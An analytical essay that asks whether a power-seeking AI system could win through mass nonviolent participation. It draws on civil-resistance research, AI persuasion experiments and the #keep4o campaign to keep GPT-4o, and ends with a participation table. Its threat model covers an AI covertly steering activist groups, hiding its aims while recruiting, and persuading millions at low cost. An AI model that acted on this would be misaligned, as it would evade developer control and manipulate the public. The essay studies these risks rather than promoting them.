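# Could AI Systems Gain Power Through Mass Participation, and Would They Need It?

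## How nonviolent campaigns turn numbers into power

An AI challenger is an AI system or group of systems that seeks power its developers and governments do not want it to have. It might recruit people to its cause, or it might run more copies of itself and recruit nobody. A challenger that recruits would be attempting what human campaigns have attempted. For one that relies on copies, the record of those campaigns mostly shows what human participants have contributed and the copies would have to replace.

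These campaigns used nonviolent resistance, in which unarmed people apply pressure outside lobbying and elections through protests, strikes, boycotts and refusal to cooperate. It can be highly disruptive, and most people who have practised it had no principled objection to violence. Research on it long consisted of case studies, many of famous successes such as Solidarity in Poland. Political scientists began to count wins and losses systematically only in the 2000s.

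### Why rulers are vulnerable to unarmed people

The theory of nonviolent action comes largely from Gene Sharp, an American scholar who catalogued 198 forms of it in the 1970s. His premise was that rulers depend on the cooperation of the ruled. They need other people to collect taxes, run power stations and fire on crowds, and those people can stop. In Harvard Kennedy School's *Mightier Than the Sword*, a podcast interview, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth explains that these people belong to different "pillars of support", and that the pillar that matters most varies from one government to the next. A military regime needs its colonels, while a regime funded by a few rich families needs their money. In Sharp's view, a regime only seems permanent, and this helps it survive because people who believe it is permanent don't challenge it.

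Leverage is the pressure a group can apply by withdrawing something its opponent depends on. A few hundred power-station engineers may have a great deal of leverage, while a large crowd has little if the government needs nothing from them.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Nonviolent resistance proves potent weapon*, Chenoweth gives the example of the boycott of white-owned businesses in apartheid South Africa. Black workers kept earning wages from those businesses but stopped buying from them. After several months the owners were in crisis and demanded relief from the government. P. W. Botha resigned, F. W. de Klerk took over in 1989, and negotiations with the African National Congress followed. Apartheid ended for other reasons too, but the boycott shows how much preparation it can take to gain leverage. Township organisers had stocked up on food and other necessities beforehand, and had even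 arranged for Christmas presents, so that boycotters could hold out longer than the shops.

### The evidence from 323 campaigns

Chenoweth was at first sceptical of nonviolent resistance. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth was finishing a doctorate on terrorism in 2006 and attended a workshop that presented a series of nonviolent victories, but kept thinking of the defeats in Hungary in 1956, Burma in 1988 and Tiananmen Square. Another participant, Maria Stephan, challenged Chenoweth to design a study that would settle the question.

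Stephan and Chenoweth published their first results in 2008 in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They define a campaign as a series of observable, continuous tactics in pursuit of a political objective. Unlike a riot, it has recognisable leaders and often a name, and it can last from days to years. According to Harvard Magazine, it must also have at least 1,000 participants. Nearly all the campaigns aimed to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. The American civil rights movement is not included because it sought none of these things.

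A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated aim within two years of its end and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Campaigns that won significant concessions but fell short of their aim were "limited successes", and all others, including those still running in 2006, were failures. Harvard Magazine describes a stricter time limit for success, one year from the campaign's peak, under which India's independence struggle was only a partial success.

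By this count, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. Where the government responded with violence, the ratio of full successes to failures was more than six times as high for nonviolent campaigns as for violent ones, after Stephan and Chenoweth controlled for outside support, the target country's level of democracy and several other factors.

Nonviolent campaigns also have far more active participants than armed rebellions, Dahl, Gates and colleagues find in *Accounting for numbers* (2021). They note that several successful campaigns mobilised more than 100,000 people. The same difference appeared within East Timor's resistance to Indonesia, which invaded in 1975. According to Stephan and Chenoweth, the guerrillas never fielded more than 1,500 fighters, while the nonviolent movement that took the lead from 1988 drew in tens of thousands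 of people and found allies among Indonesian students.

### From participation to defection

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the book that followed the article, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) argue that nonviolent campaigns win more often because more people, and more varied people, can join them. This is the participation advantage. Participation here means visible, active involvement, not sympathy. The activist archive Commons Library quotes Chenoweth as saying that the people in the streets are usually "the tip of the iceberg". Without thorough opinion polling, nobody can calculate how much wider sympathy a movement needs.

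*Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023), a replication of the book's results, lists four barriers to participation that nonviolent action is said to lower: physical, informational, moral and commitment barriers. The physical barrier is lower because joining a consumer boycott requires none of the training, equipment or stamina that a guerrilla needs, so children, the old and the disabled can take part. The moral barrier is lower because many people who would never shoot a policeman are willing to join a boycott.

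Information matters because a small protest is dangerous and a large one much less so, so people want to know what others are doing before they join. Chenoweth gives the example of someone at an apartment window who has heard a rumour of an uprising. That person would sensibly stay indoors if the street were empty, but may well join if a hundred people are walking past on their way to the square. People at other windows then see one more person in the crowd, which may encourage them to join too. An armed group, by contrast, has to hide from the police and therefore from most potential recruits.

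Nonviolent campaigns usually require less commitment than armed ones, since a protester can march on Saturday and be back at work on Monday, which a fighter in the hills usually cannot do. But Dahl and colleagues point out that participation in nonviolent campaigns can be fickle, because organisers can rarely reward people for staying or punish them for leaving.

With enough people, a campaign can make the existing order harder to maintain through a general strike or a mass refusal to pay taxes. Large numbers also help it survive arrests and setbacks, which matters because the average nonviolent campaign in Chenoweth's data lasts about three years. A large, diverse membership also brings more ideas and more possible tactics. In Latin America, for example, people have protested by banging pots and pans inside their homes at night, which is hard to ignore and hard for the police to disperse.

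Dahl and colleagues use a simple model in which a movement's power against the government depends on how many people it mobilises. A nonviolent campaign has almost no power when it is small and gains it only as more people join. Even a tiny armed group, by contrast, can do damage. They cite estimates that the Greek organisation 17 November, with some 20 active members, cut foreign investment and tourism revenue by about 12 percent. In the model, a group that can never attract many people gains nothing by giving up violence, even if doing so would bring in more supporters.

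The last step is defection, or a loyalty shift, in which the opponent's supporters or agents refuse its orders or change sides. Chenoweth considers defection one of the most important factors in when a campaign wins, and says that numbers matter because they can provoke it. One way this happens is through what Stephan and Chenoweth call backfire. The rest of the regime unites when soldiers shoot armed rebels, but shooting unarmed people is more likely to disgust onlookers. Soldiers facing an unarmed crowd also have less to fear from changing sides, because nobody in it is trying to kill them.

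The variety of participants matters as much as their number. In October 2000, crowds from all over Serbia converged on Belgrade after Slobodan Milošević fraudulently claimed to have won an election. Police who had been willing to beat student activists now faced grandparents and provincial mayors, and they ignored an order to open fire. They told interviewers they thought they had seen a neighbour, their own child, or a man who sold them cheap liquor on Saturdays in the crowd. Police could make this difference by refusing one order at the critical moment, without joining the protest.

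The statistical support for this step is uneven. Stephan and Chenoweth estimate that large-scale defection by the security forces multiplies a nonviolent campaign's odds of success by about 46. A campaign with odds of 1 to 2 would move to 23 to 1. They find no significant effect for violent campaigns. They also expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but found no significant difference. They suggest that their measure, which covers only soldiers and police, misses shifts among civilians and officials, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

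There is also some reason to doubt the factor of 46. It comes from only 94 campaigns, and the data set does not show whether the security forces defected before or after the outcome was clear. This matters because some defections bring a government down, while others happen once it is already falling. By Chenoweth's own account, the Belgrade police could see that Milošević was finished.

### The Philippines, 1986

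Ferdinand Marcos had ruled the Philippines under martial law from 1972, with American support. By the early 1980s, the communist guerrillas of the New People's Army had spread to every region of the country, and scholars expected either the guerrillas or a military coup to remove him. Stephan and Chenoweth describe how an unarmed movement removed him instead, and the case illustrates every step of their argument.

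In 1983 a military escort killed the opposition leader Benigno Aquino at Manila airport as he returned from exile. The killing strengthened the opposition. About two million people of every class came to the funeral procession, the Catholic hierarchy began to denounce the Marcos regime's abuses, and the business community of Makati, Manila's financial district, organised weekly demonstrations. People who would never have joined a guerrilla army could march or join a transport strike. They could also learn about the opposition from the church's radio station and newspaper, even though Marcos controlled most of the media. When Marcos called a snap election for February 1986, a citizens' organisation trained 500,000 volunteers to monitor it. Aquino's widow, Corazón, ran against him and insisted that her supporters remain nonviolent.

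After Marcos declared himself the winner of the election, Corazón Aquino led a rally of two million people. A campaign of disobedience followed that directly targeted the regime's sources of support. Filipinos went on general strike, boycotted the state media and the businesses of Marcos's cronies, and withdrew their money from crony-controlled banks.

The defections came next, though they didn't fit the theory neatly because they began with a military plot. Disaffected officers under Juan Ponce Enrile had been planning to attack the presidential palace. When the regime discovered the plan, the plotters barricaded themselves in two camps outside Manila, where General Fidel Ramos joined them and declared his support for Aquino. Archbishop Jaime Sin called on the population to support them. Hundreds of thousands of people, including nuns and priests, placed themselves between Marcos's tanks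 and the mutineers while television cameras broadcast the scene abroad. The tanks withdrew, and soldiers and officers mutinied across the country.

The first defectors had their own grievances and their own plot, but the crowd kept them alive. It also made it possible for the tank crews, and then everyone else in uniform, to refuse orders. Years of guerrilla war had not produced such defections, because soldiers could not expect to be safe with the guerrillas. Marcos also depended on American military and economic aid, and he agreed to leave only after the US government made clear that the aid would end. On 25 February, American helicopters took him and his entourage to an air base, and from there they flew to Hawaii.

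Two years later, a campaign in Burma drew mass participation, but the army stayed loyal to the regime. Hundreds of thousands of students, monks, workers and civil servants joined a nationwide strike in August 1988. Troops fired on them with automatic weapons and killed more than 1,000 people in three days. The opposition won about 80 percent of the seats in a 1990 election, but the military stayed in power.

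### How far the measured gap can be trusted

Critics have repeatedly challenged the figures of 53 and 26 percent. Dworschak reproduced the coefficients from the 2011 book's regressions, but in three of the eight models the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant. The book had marked those estimates as highly significant based on a joint test of nonviolence and the number of participants. This is less damaging to the theory than it sounds, because if nonviolence works by attracting participants, a model that holds the number of participants constant removes most of the effect it is supposed to measure.

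Missing cases are a more serious worry. Movements that topple a government get recorded whatever their methods. Failed insurgencies usually do too, because people die in them, but a nonviolent movement that fails early may leave almost no record. Dworschak reports that one scholar searched for overlooked campaigns in South America and found 13. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth has accepted that the first data set missed some cases, but questioned whether that search used the same criteria. In Dworschak's simulations, adding one failed nonviolent campaign to the sample was enough, on average, to overturn the main finding.

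Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, saying that the book misreported some of its results in its own favour. They conclude that the cross-national data give no clear basis for calling nonviolent campaigns substantially more effective than violent ones, but add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026.

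The direction of causation is also uncertain. Dahl and colleagues argue that movements with a large potential following tend to choose nonviolence because they expect it to work for them, while those with a small one turn to violence. Some of the gap in success rates may therefore come from differences between the movements that choose each method rather than from the methods themselves.

The advantage also seems to depend on who is protesting. In a 2022 study that Borbáth and Dollbaum later re-examined, Manekin and Mitts found that nonviolent campaigns succeed less often when the participants belong to excluded or minority ethnic groups. This fits the Belgrade story, since police are less likely to recognize a relative in a crowd from a group they don't mix with.

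The claim that nonviolence by itself doubles a movement's chances of success looks weak. The explanation of how large campaigns win, when they do, is better supported because it rests on cases like the Philippines as well as on the regressions, and critics such as Dahl and colleagues also assume that nonviolent pressure needs large numbers of people.

### The 3.5 percent rule

The best-known figure in this field comes from a talk Chenoweth gave in 2013, not from the book. Chenoweth said that no government had withstood a challenge in which 3.5 percent of the population mobilised against it during a peak event. Activists adopted that share as a target, which in the United States would mean nearly 12 million people.

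Chenoweth has since qualified the rule, calling it a description of past movements and a tendency rather than a law in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020). Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed decisively even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak, and Harvard Magazine lists Brunei as another exception. Most successful mass movements never reached 3.5 percent. Organisation, momentum and strategy probably matter about as much as size, and a movement often needs them before it can grow that large.

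A movement that treats the 3.5 percent threshold as a goal in itself may reach it without broader public support, and then it has no assurance of winning. In the historical cases, the marchers represented many more people who agreed with them but stayed at home, and an official or a general looking at the square could infer that. He could infer much less about the public from a crowd that represented only itself.

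### The decline since 2010

Nonviolent campaigns have been failing more often. According to Harvard Magazine, their success rate was 65 percent in the 1990s, the highest on record, and has been below 34 percent since 2010. In the narrower category of mass movements that demanded democracy, governments have defeated about 90 percent since 2010, according to the Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard's Ash Center. Armed campaigns have also become rarer and less effective over the same years, so the decline does not suggest that violence now works better.

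Chenoweth first suspected a statistical effect, since the past 25 years have seen more nonviolent campaigns than the previous 100, but came to think that the conflicts themselves had changed. Part of the change is that movements now rely more on street demonstrations alone, which have become easy to call. Thirty years ago, gathering a crowd of 200,000 took long preparation, during which people settled their disputes, agreed on a message and trained for the police response. Today a well-publicised post may draw the same crowd, so its size is weaker evidence of what the organisers could do next.

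Governments have also learned to control what people hear, to provoke violence inside a movement to discredit it, and to arrest organisers selectively instead of firing into crowds. In 2011 the Sudanese government set up a Facebook page for a protest it had invented. About 17,000 people said they would attend, which gave the authorities a list of names, and arrests followed.

Chenoweth puts most weight on the fall in defections, especially among security forces. Regimes now train soldiers and police to resist second thoughts like those of the Belgrade police, and they purge officers whose loyalty is in doubt. Some bring in outsiders for the worst of the repression. Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain, for example, and a Saudi soldier in Manama is unlikely to recognise anyone in the crowd. Automated forces would take this approach further.

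Chenoweth advises movements in this position to look for other pillars. If the army stays loyal, business owners or other parts of the elite may be less so. Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking recently found that well-aimed pressure on such groups can set off a cascade of defections, and that campaigns with very few participants have sometimes won this way.

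## Whether AI can persuade people and get them to act

A campaign can grow through persuasion, which changes what people believe or favour, or through mobilisation, which gets people who already sympathise with it to act. An AI challenger that wanted the participation advantage would need to mobilise people and probably persuade them too. Much of the evidence on whether it could comes from experiments that Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), has run with colleagues since late 2024.

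### AI against skilled human persuaders

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, their agreement rose 9.4 points more than a control group's, and a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model.

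Models trained with ten times as much computing power were only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade could have a larger effect. It made one small open-source model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, which was then one of OpenAI's leading models. So a challenger could be persuasive without being the most capable AI system, and so could an AI arguing against it.

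That left open whether AI could beat people who are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations. The 6,923 people whom a human or an AI tried to persuade were not told which it was. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten UK policy stances.

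The researchers tried hard to find humans who could beat the AI. They started with ordinary survey workers, then ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 of them and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Finally, the researchers recruited canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

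| Human persuaders | Number | Shift over control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. AI kept its lead on all ten issues, and none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's.

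AI's lead came from the length and speed of its replies. They averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the estimated difference in persuasion between it and the coached debaters was zero, give or take 1.7 points. The slower AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to think the partner had lied.

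AI can deliver that volume in a chat window, but a doorstep conversation can go no faster than people can speak. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test spoken persuasion. They also paired strangers with strangers, and a friend or workmate might be more persuasive than a debating champion.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a control conversation, the share of the bonus donated rose by 21.3 percentage points with AI and by 6.6 with the canvassers. Much of this gap came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything is more relevant to a movement that needs participants, and AI's lead over the canvassers on that measure was 6 percentage points.

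### How fast the effects fade

In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they did with it.

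Studies with shorter follow-ups found the effect already declining. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants in the United States should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Support immediately rose by about 13 points and was still up by about 5 points five weeks later. A video of a teacher making the same case worked equally well, and its effect faded at about the same rate.

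The effects of political persuasion normally fade, and AI's effects lasted at least as well as the human ones. Some effect remained after ten months, which is also some evidence that participants had not just told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But nonviolent campaigns often take years, and a challenger that talked to people once would lose most of its gains long before the end. It could talk to them again, since repeating a conversation is very easy for an AI. It is unclear whether repetition would maintain the effect, increase it or merely annoy people.

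### Mobilising people who already agree

Persuading people does little for a campaign unless they also act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask UK adults to sign real petitions from organisations such as the Woodland Trust and Save the Children. To sign, participants had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and accept updates from the organisation. The conversations, which averaged about seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects were comparable to, and in many cases larger than, those in other randomised trials of petition-signing that the researchers reviewed, including some with face-to-face canvassing.

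The researchers found no correlation between AI's effect on support for a petition and its effect on signing, either across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment or across the eight strategies in the second. With so few combinations to compare, they could have missed a moderate correlation. But giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still increased signing by 16 points.

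Attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, but the pattern fits the distinction political scientists already draw between persuasion and mobilisation.

This is a problem for a challenger that starts with few sympathisers. The petitions were for causes such as trees, disabled children and farm animals, which many people already supported but had never signed anything for. AI got some of them to sign. An AI system trying to escape its developer's control may not have such supporters. If a million people in the UK sympathised with it and it mobilised all of them, it would still have fewer than half of the 2.4 million people that the 3.5 percent rule implies.

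An AI system would first have to create sympathisers, and AI is fairly good at that. In the experiments with human persuaders, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a stance supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. But those experiments covered ordinary policy questions, and people might be harder to persuade that an AI system should have more power. New converts may also be less willing to act than the long-standing supporters who signed the petitions. The petition experiments involved a single conversation, so they don't show whether AI could convert people and then mobilise them before the conversion fades.

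A challenger might avoid this step by mobilising people for something they already want that also helps the challenger, such as defeating a particular regulation. Their help would last as long as the two aims coincided. They might well stop once they had won, or once they learned who else was benefiting.

### What 2.4 million signatures would take

Suppose, all the same, that a challenger had a cause as popular as those petitions and wanted 2.4 million more signatures than it would otherwise get. At 19.7 extra signatures for every 100 conversations, the sum is:

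2.4 million ÷ 0.197 ≈ 12 million conversations

12 million × 7 minutes ≈ 1.4 million hours

A canvasser who worked 1,700 hours a year would need more than 800 years to hold 12 million conversations. With 100,000 copies of an AI model talking to different people at the same time, it would take about 14 hours if everyone were available. Chen and colleagues spent about 5 cents on computing per conversation, so 12 million conversations would cost roughly $600,000. If the effect were 12.8 points, as in the first petition experiment, the challenger would need about 19 million conversations, which would still cost less than $1 million.

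Paying participants would be the main expense. Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour, and at that rate 1.4 million hours would cost about £17 million. The challenger would also need 12 million different participants, more than one in six people in the UK.

Signing a petition also takes very little effort. In the first petition experiment, participants could raise money for the organisation by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, at 3 pence a click. Talking to AI added only 2.3 clicks, and that gain was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. A strike or a boycott of several months requires far more from people than clicking does, and the Burmese strikers of 1988 risked their lives.

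A petition can collect names for a year, but the 2.4 million people would have to turn out at the same time. If willingness to act fades about as fast as attitudes do, the challenger would have to hold most of its conversations shortly before the event or keep going back to the same people. Even then, the 2.4 million would be individuals who had each talked to a chatbot, and they might not form a movement.

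### Getting people to talk to it

Everyone in these experiments had signed up for a paid survey. Outside surveys, most people ignore invitations to talk to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who would talk to it. The advertisement reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations (about 0.9 percent) in which the person made at least two statements. The rate in the 2026 US midterm campaign looks similar. One firm in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) says more than 3 million AI texts led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 percent.

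If 0.9 percent of the people shown its advertisement started a conversation, a challenger would have to show it to about 1.4 billion people, some 20 times the population of the UK, to get 12 million conversations.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to how well a message works on each person and too little to how many people it reaches. The petition calculation supports this. Doubling AI's success rate at getting signatures would halve the number of conversations the challenger needs, while raising the share of people willing to talk from 1 percent to 10 percent would bring in ten times as many recruits from the same advertising.

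Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video advertising, but their assumptions favour the chatbot. They assume that it would work as well on the public as on survey participants, while an advertisement would have only 1 percent of its experimental effect, the lowest figure from any of the 12 experts they consulted. At the experts' median figure of 14 percent, advertising would cost about $7 per voter persuaded. AI conversation may therefore be a more expensive way to persuade large numbers of voters than the advertising that campaigns already buy.

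Payment only partly explains why people talk to AI. In the 2025 experiments, participants could collect their fee after two exchanges with the AI, but they averaged seven. Many people also talk to AI without being invited to. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites Pew Research Center figures showing that about half of American adults use chatbots, and describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT.

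Shortly before the midterms, Yale researchers studied about 2,500 people who use chatbots at least weekly. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026), 36 percent of them asked for help choosing a Senate candidate, and once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 percent of conversations. These were regular users in a study about elections, whereas in a Pew survey that October, only 8 percent of Americans said they had used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections.

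An AI system seeking power would find it much easier to reach people if it were already a popular assistant than if it had escaped and had to approach strangers. People would already consult it every day, so it wouldn't need to buy advertisements. But a popular assistant usually runs on computers that its developer controls. A developer that noticed it pushing millions of users towards the same cause could retrain it or shut it down.

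### Platform checks and rival persuaders

An escaped challenger would need accounts on messaging services and social networks. Hackenburg and colleagues note that verification systems already restrict access to these platforms, and they expect the restrictions to tighten as AI becomes more powerful. Even imperfect checks could hinder a plan that depends on 12 million conversations, though they would do much less against a challenger that only wanted to win over a handful of engineers or officials.

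AI outreach has become an ordinary campaign tool. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate and hold personalised text conversations with thousands of voters at once, though some people in the industry think political texts will stay annoying whoever writes them. A platform that blocked every AI-written political message would also block messages from these campaigns. If the platform allowed those messages, a challenger could try to send its own through a campaign or a texting firm.

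Governments and developers would have persuasive AI as well. Where both sides have access to the best systems, Hackenburg and colleagues expect the companies that build and control those systems to gain power, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Those companies would be among an AI challenger's opponents. It would also help them that larger models are only slightly more persuasive. If the 2025 pattern still holds, a challenger trained with ten times as much computing power as the models arguing against it would be less than two points more persuasive.

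The defenders could also point out false claims in what the challenger tells people. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, but about 30 percent of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. People rarely notice false claims on their own, but they might if another AI pointed them out.

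There is some evidence that hearing both sides helps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI debaters defended opposing statements over three rounds, and human judges corrected their judgments as a result. The debate format ensures that judges hear both sides, but someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening may never hear the opposing case. Nobody seems to have tested what happens when two AIs try to persuade the same person in separate conversations.

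Rivals may also find it easier to reverse persuasion than mobilisation. A good counterargument can change someone's opinion back, but it can't undo a donation or a march that has already happened.

### Distrust of AI

So far, people mostly don't discount arguments because they come from a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved them by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label that identified it as AI. The label added little information, since at least 98 percent of every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues also found no difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI and one that claimed to be human.

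People reacted much more strongly when they learned what the chatbot was trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for and an order to conceal its purpose. The effect fell to 6.3 points in that group. Participants in the group also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

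Such warnings don't always work this well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) told participants that a chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products as sponsored, but more than half still chose one. However, people probably have less reason to resist a sponsored product than a bid for power.

A challenger whose aims were public would be in much the same position as the chatbot with the published instructions. It might do worse, because that chatbot was only promoting an ordinary policy. The chatbot kept half of its effect among paid participants, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that people in a real campaign could simply ignore it. A challenger therefore has a strong reason to hide its aims while it recruits. But a campaign has a stated political aim, and people who joined under a false one would not have agreed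 to the real one.

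## Whether persuaded people would form a movement

If a chatbot persuaded a million people in separate conversations, they would share an opinion, but most wouldn't know any of the others. A campaign needs people who will take risks for each other and carry on after a defeat.

### What holds a campaign together

Even strong agreement with a cause doesn't guarantee that someone will take part. In 1964, American civil rights groups accepted nearly a thousand volunteers, mostly students, for Freedom Summer, a project to register Black voters in Mississippi. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers as the project began. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam compared the application forms of 720 people who went with those of 239 who withdrew. Both groups strongly supported the project. Those who went belonged to more political organisations,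 had more experience of activism, and were more likely to have close friends who were also going.

People find it harder to back out of a protest when a friend is already on the way there. Friends also pass on information that people trust, and they help with bail or childcare when something goes wrong. Organisations provide such support on a larger scale, as the township organisers did when they stocked up on food before the South African boycott. Organisations also keep a campaign going between protests.

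People recruited by a chatbot would each be connected to the chatbot but not to each other, so if its developer switched it off, nothing would connect them. An AI challenger could try to fix this by introducing supporters who live near each other and arranging for them to meet. Organised supporters would be far more useful to it than isolated ones, but also harder to control, because people who know and trust each other can make decisions without it. They might compare what it has told each of them and conclude that they want something else.

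Sharing risk is harder for an AI. People follow an organiser into danger partly because the organiser is in danger too. An AI challenger risks being shut down, but police can't beat it up, and supporters may question whether they should go to prison for it.

A campaign also needs different kinds of people. Few of a hundred thousand software enthusiasts would have relatives in the army or jobs in government ministries. AI might be good at recruiting dockers, bank clerks and tax officials as well, since it can make a different case to each person. But this could backfire if the recruits later met and discovered that it had promised them incompatible things.

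### Three kinds of AI-related movement

People might campaign openly for an AI that has asked for their help, work for a human cause without knowing that an AI is steering it, or campaign for an AI that never asked them to. Exposing the AI's role would affect these movements very differently.

An AI that campaigns openly has the least to hide, provided it has been honest about its aims, but it would have difficulty finding supporters. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025) reports that 38 percent of US adults in a 2023 survey supported legal rights for sentient AI, and one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient. But 69 percent supported a ban on sentient AI, and 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Some people must have supported both rights and a ban, which is consistent if they think nobody should create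 a being that would then need protection.

More recent polling also shows public support for restriction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 US adults. It found that 64 percent wanted developers never to build superhuman AI, or not to build it until they could prove it safe and controllable. The 38 percent who favoured rights were answering a question about sentient AI in general, and presumably fewer would want a particular AI challenger to succeed.

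A challenger could avoid this problem by covertly steering an existing group with a popular cause, perhaps advising it while posing as a donor or an anonymous strategist. If somebody exposed the AI, the members' grievance would still be real, but they would ask which of the group's decisions had been their own, and their opponents would keep raising the question. The group might well survive by throwing the AI out. The challenger would then lose its influence over the movement, and other groups would start checking who their own advisers were.

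When people campaign for an AI that never asked them to, there may be no secret to expose, because they know what they are supporting and have their own reasons. But the AI doesn't control what they demand or when they stop. The campaign to save GPT-4o appears to be the best example so far.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o without notice. Users protested on X and Reddit, and many complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a question-and-answer session. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within five days (Clubic, *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé*, 2026).

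The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that this remains the movement's only victory. In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was passing sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o. They objected, but OpenAI described the switching as a safety measure and continued it. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

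The campaigners then revived an old petition, posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions and flooded the comments on Altman's livestream. Chinese users, who have to get round their government's block on ChatGPT, wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their 'romantic' companion*, which relays a Wired report. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) demanded the model's return, a public apology and the release of its weights, the numbers needed to run it independently. It threatened a "Global Cancellation Strike" if OpenAI refused. OpenAI still retired the model on schedule.

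| Form of involvement | People |
|---|---|
| Chose GPT-4o on a given day, early 2026 | about 800,000 |
| Signed the main petition by October 2026 | 23,930 |
| Posted with the #keep4o hashtag, August 2025 to March 2026 | 6,270 accounts |
| Signed a petition to release the weights | 472 |
| Attended a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters | just over 30 |

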